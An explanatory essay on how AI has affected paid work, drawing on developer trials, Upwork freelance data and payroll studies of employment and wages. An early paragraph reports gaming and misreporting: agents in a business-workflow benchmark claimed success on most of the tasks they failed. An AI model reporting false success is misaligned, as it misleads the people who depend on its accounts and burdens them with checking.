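Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours to write, and an AI draft takes two hours to check properly. If the employee has to start again whenever the draft is bad, using AI saves time only when more than one draft in five is good enough. If checking takes five hours, more than half the drafts must be good enough. Repairing a bad draft can take less time than starting again, but it didn't for Ho's article, even after forty comments.

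Checking also takes skill, because AI systems rarely point out their own mistakes. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers tests in which AI agents carry out a workflow across several business applications. In one analysis of models from earlier in 2026 and before, GPT-5.4 had reported success in 84% of its failures, Claude Opus in 72% and Gemini in 91%. Zapier has an interest in the subject because it sells automation software, but Astra's pilot experiment went wrong in the same way. Raising the token budget would have been an easy fix, but noticing that the finding was false was harder. The BCG consultants using GPT-4 similarly wrote persuasive memos about the wrong brand.

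In a 2025 trial, METR tested whether AI sped up 16 experienced open-source developers working on software projects they already knew well. The developers supplied 246 tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, though they had expected it to make them faster and still believed afterwards that it had. The trial used tools from early 2025, so its result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The developers' misjudgment may be more likely to persist with newer tools, and it is a reason to be wary of surveys in which workers estimate how much time AI saves them.

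METR began a larger follow-up later in 2025, but reported in February 2026 that it could not trust the results. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without it. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most, so the trial would tend to underestimate the benefit. It was also hard to time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but concluded that measuring the speedup would require a different design.

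## What has happened to paid work

Some of the most detailed records of whether clients and employers keep paying people come from Upwork, the marketplace that was the source of most projects in the Remote Labor Index. Upwork's clients mostly hire for one piece of work at a time. A client who no longer needs a freelancer stops posting jobs, so a change in demand can show up there sooner than in payrolls.

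### Fewer small jobs, larger AI projects

A November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork reported that freelance clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), from an Indian business news site, gives the figures on pay through April 2026. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for other postings in the same subcategory and month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The larger budgets therefore seem to pay mostly for more work, although the budget and hours figures come from different sets of contracts.

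Both companies have an interest in finding that AI leads to bigger projects, since OpenAI sells a tool that clients might use instead of a freelancer and Upwork earns money when clients hire. The figures are still more modest than those in Upwork's marketing. *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* put the hourly premium for AI-related work at more than 40%. If the 1.5% figure is right, most of that premium probably exists because AI jobs tend to be in better-paid categories.

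Small freelance jobs have done worse. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese report on freelance platforms, says Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. It also cites the data firm Vollna, which counted more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025. Postings fell by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3%.

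These counts can't isolate the effect of AI. Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories in 2025, and the whole market shrank by 19.1% in the first half of 2026, so something broader may also have reduced demand.

Some kinds of work have grown. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, though average income per contract fell by 13%, according to Huxiu. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) cites a Guardian report that listings for cleaning up poor AI output rose by 87%. Freelancers complained that clients offered too little for this cleanup work.

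### What happened to 49,610 freelancers

To separate the effect of AI from that of a general slump, researchers can compare work that AI does easily with work that it does not. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, did this for 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had opened at least one contract in 2022. They counted each freelancer's new contracts per quarter from the start of 2021 to March 2026, about 2.26 million in total.

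They gave each freelancer an AI exposure score based on their line of work. The score is the share of an occupation's tasks for which a language model alone could at least halve the time needed without lowering quality. Siddiq and Zhang rescaled it so that translation, the most exposed work, scored 1. They then fitted this equation:

log(1 + contracts) = a + b × exposure + c × post + θ × (exposure × post)

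Here "post" is 1 from the last quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 0 before that. The coefficient θ measures how much more demand changed for the most exposed work than for unexposed work such as audio production. The estimate is −0.0725, a relative fall of about 7.0%. For the last four quarters, the fall was 9.6%. These percentages apply to the number of contracts plus one, so the fall in contracts themselves was probably somewhat larger.

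Before ChatGPT, demand for exposed and unexposed work had moved roughly in parallel, which makes the comparison more credible. But the sample excludes anyone who joined Upwork after 2022, so if clients moved from established translators to newcomers, that shift would appear as lost demand. It also excludes people who closed their accounts, which could make the losses look smaller than they were.

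Siddiq and Zhang also asked what helps a freelancer get hired. They built a model that predicted each freelancer's contracts from four kinds of profile information: self-description, education and work history, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. They refitted the model with every combination of the four and averaged how much each one changed the prediction. In the most exposed work, the combined contribution of the first three fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed work, while the contribution of hourly rate rose by 1.1%.

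Much of the 7.8% follows automatically, because the four contributions must add up to predicted demand, which had fallen. The rise in price is more informative. Siddiq and Zhang interpret it as commoditisation, meaning clients increasingly see freelancers as interchangeable and choose the cheaper ones.

Two further comparisons are consistent with this. In the last four quarters, the advantage of freelancers with strong profiles shrank by about 10% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers. But when Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among types of work, they got a result as large as the first in about 17% of trials, as large as the second in about 12%, and both together in only 0.5%. This evidence makes commoditisation plausible, but it is weaker than the evidence for the fall in demand.

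### How demand could fall while agents failed

In the same period, AI agents failed more than 95% of Remote Labor Index projects. One explanation is that clients were doing small writing and translation jobs themselves with a chatbot, while the index mostly tests design, video, audio and 3D work. The exposure scores before rescaling fit this explanation well.

| Type of work on Upwork | AI exposure score |
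|---|---|
| General translation | 0.80 |
| Article and blog writing | 0.615 |
| Customer service | 0.545 |
| 3D modelling and CAD | 0.18 |
| Architecture | 0.163 |
| Animation | 0.05 |
| Full-stack software development | 0.053 |
| Graphic design | 0 |
| Audio production | 0 |

Media work is near the bottom, so the relative fall that Siddiq and Zhang measured is mainly in work the index barely covers. An earlier analysis of 1.4 million job listings from July 2021 to July 2023 offers some support. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports that after ChatGPT's launch, listings for easily automated work, including writing, fell by an average of 21% relative to more manual work.

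However, that analysis also found falling demand for coding and design, which score close to zero in the table. The scores describe what a language model could do without an image generator or a programming scaffold, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do in either field today. If AI also reduced demand for designers and programmers, Siddiq and Zhang's comparison group was losing work too, and the effect on translators is larger than they estimated.

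Clients may also accept work below the professional standard the index requires. A café owner who can use AI to make a passable poster for almost nothing may not care that a designer's would be better. Work can therefore disappear from Upwork even where AI falls short of professional quality. The losses among small contracts are consistent with this being common.

Siddiq and Zhang counted contracts rather than hours or income, so the decline they found may not mean that freelancers have less work. The OpenAI and Upwork study suggests that some clients now combine several small jobs into one larger project, which would reduce the number of contracts even if the amount of work stayed the same. Data on total spending by category would help show whether this explains the decline.

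### Employment: young workers, or wages?

Payroll data covers many more people, but the effects are harder to see. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP. Their August 2026 version follows the same set of US firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, through June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% from November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. They note that this agrees with earlier research, including the Yale Budget Lab's work on US jobs.

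Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), which is the study's headline figure. This does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people. There was no similar gap among experienced workers.

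Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these changes. The gap between exposed and unexposed jobs shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The two groups had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Other evidence suggests AI contributed. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks instead of to assist with them. Neither rising interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern.

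In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, drawing on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. They found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that firms adjusted employment but not base pay.

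The employment findings are easy to reconcile, because a fall among 22- to 25-year-olds might not show up in an average over all ages. The pay findings are harder to reconcile, because hiring fewer young people, who usually earn less, should raise an occupation's average wage. The wage effect was also concentrated among the lowest earners and absent among the highest. Low-wage pay had risen unusually fast during the labour shortages after the pandemic, and some of what Edlich and Slok measured may be the end of that rapid growth.

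Other studies also disagree. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) contrasts two of them. Johnston and Makridis link AI to rising employment across whole sectors, while Tucker found less hiring of early-career workers immediately after ChatGPT's release. Some of the trends Tucker found may have begun before the release. An immediate effect would also be surprising, since few firms could have reorganised their hiring around a chatbot within weeks.

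ChatGPT appeared while interest rates were rising and technology firms were scaling back their pandemic hiring, so the timing of a fall in employment after November 2022 doesn't show which of the three caused it. Comparing jobs exposed to AI with unexposed jobs rules out causes that affected both equally, but not a cause unrelated to AI that hit, say, junior programmers harder than nurses.

Employers' explanations for layoffs are also weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Some executives may prefer to tell investors that job cuts are due to AI rather than to weak sales or earlier over-hiring, while others may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Even a candid executive seldom knows how many people the firm would have kept without AI. Layoff announcements would also miss most of the effect if Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that it comes mainly through reduced hiring.

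### Why the effects are not larger

There are three competing explanations for why employment has changed so little while benchmark scores have risen so much. AI may still lack abilities that jobs require, as the trials at Epoch AI suggest. Firms may be slow to use the AI that already exists, as Mollick argued in *The Overhang* (September 2026). Or AI may be able to do the work but cost too much once failed attempts and checking are included.

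The adoption argument is strongest for large employers. A bank that wants AI to handle loan documents has to connect it to old systems, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. That can take years, while the models keep improving and the unused capability grows. The argument is much weaker for Upwork, where a client can try a chatbot immediately. Demand there fell sooner and more visibly, which is some evidence that adoption matters. But more than three years after ChatGPT's release, the most exposed freelancers had lost only around a tenth of their contracts relative to unexposed freelancers. Slow adoption can't easily explain why the loss was so small.

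Some jobs may also survive even if AI is capable, cheap and widely used. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists several reasons: customers may want to deal with a person, an institution may need someone to be accountable, and lower costs may increase demand enough that employment grows. A company that publishes a contract in German may want a human translator to take responsibility for the translation, however good the machine's version is. If so, people would still do some of this work even if AI scored perfectly on today's benchmarks.

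Better data could separate these explanations. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, firms that use AI heavily should already need fewer people for the same output than similar firms that don't. Such comparisons are difficult because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and fast-growing firms may be more likely to do so. A large company could provide much better evidence by introducing the same tools in randomly chosen offices and publishing hiring and output figures for every office. If cost is the obstacle, use should rise when developers cut prices without improving the models. To test this, researchers would need the full cost of each accepted piece of work, including the hours people spend checking it.

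Demand for freelancers on Upwork will soon provide a test of whether they have kept work because AI lacks the ability to do it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as the best earlier models on the Remote Labor Index in November 2026. If AI's weakness with media work had been protecting animators and 3D artists, demand for them should start to fall relative to other freelance work in 2027, especially for small projects. A fall would not prove this explanation, because a higher success rate also lowers the cost of each accepted project, which could itself reduce demand for freelancers. But if demand held up while clients used the new models widely, missing ability would look like a poor explanation.
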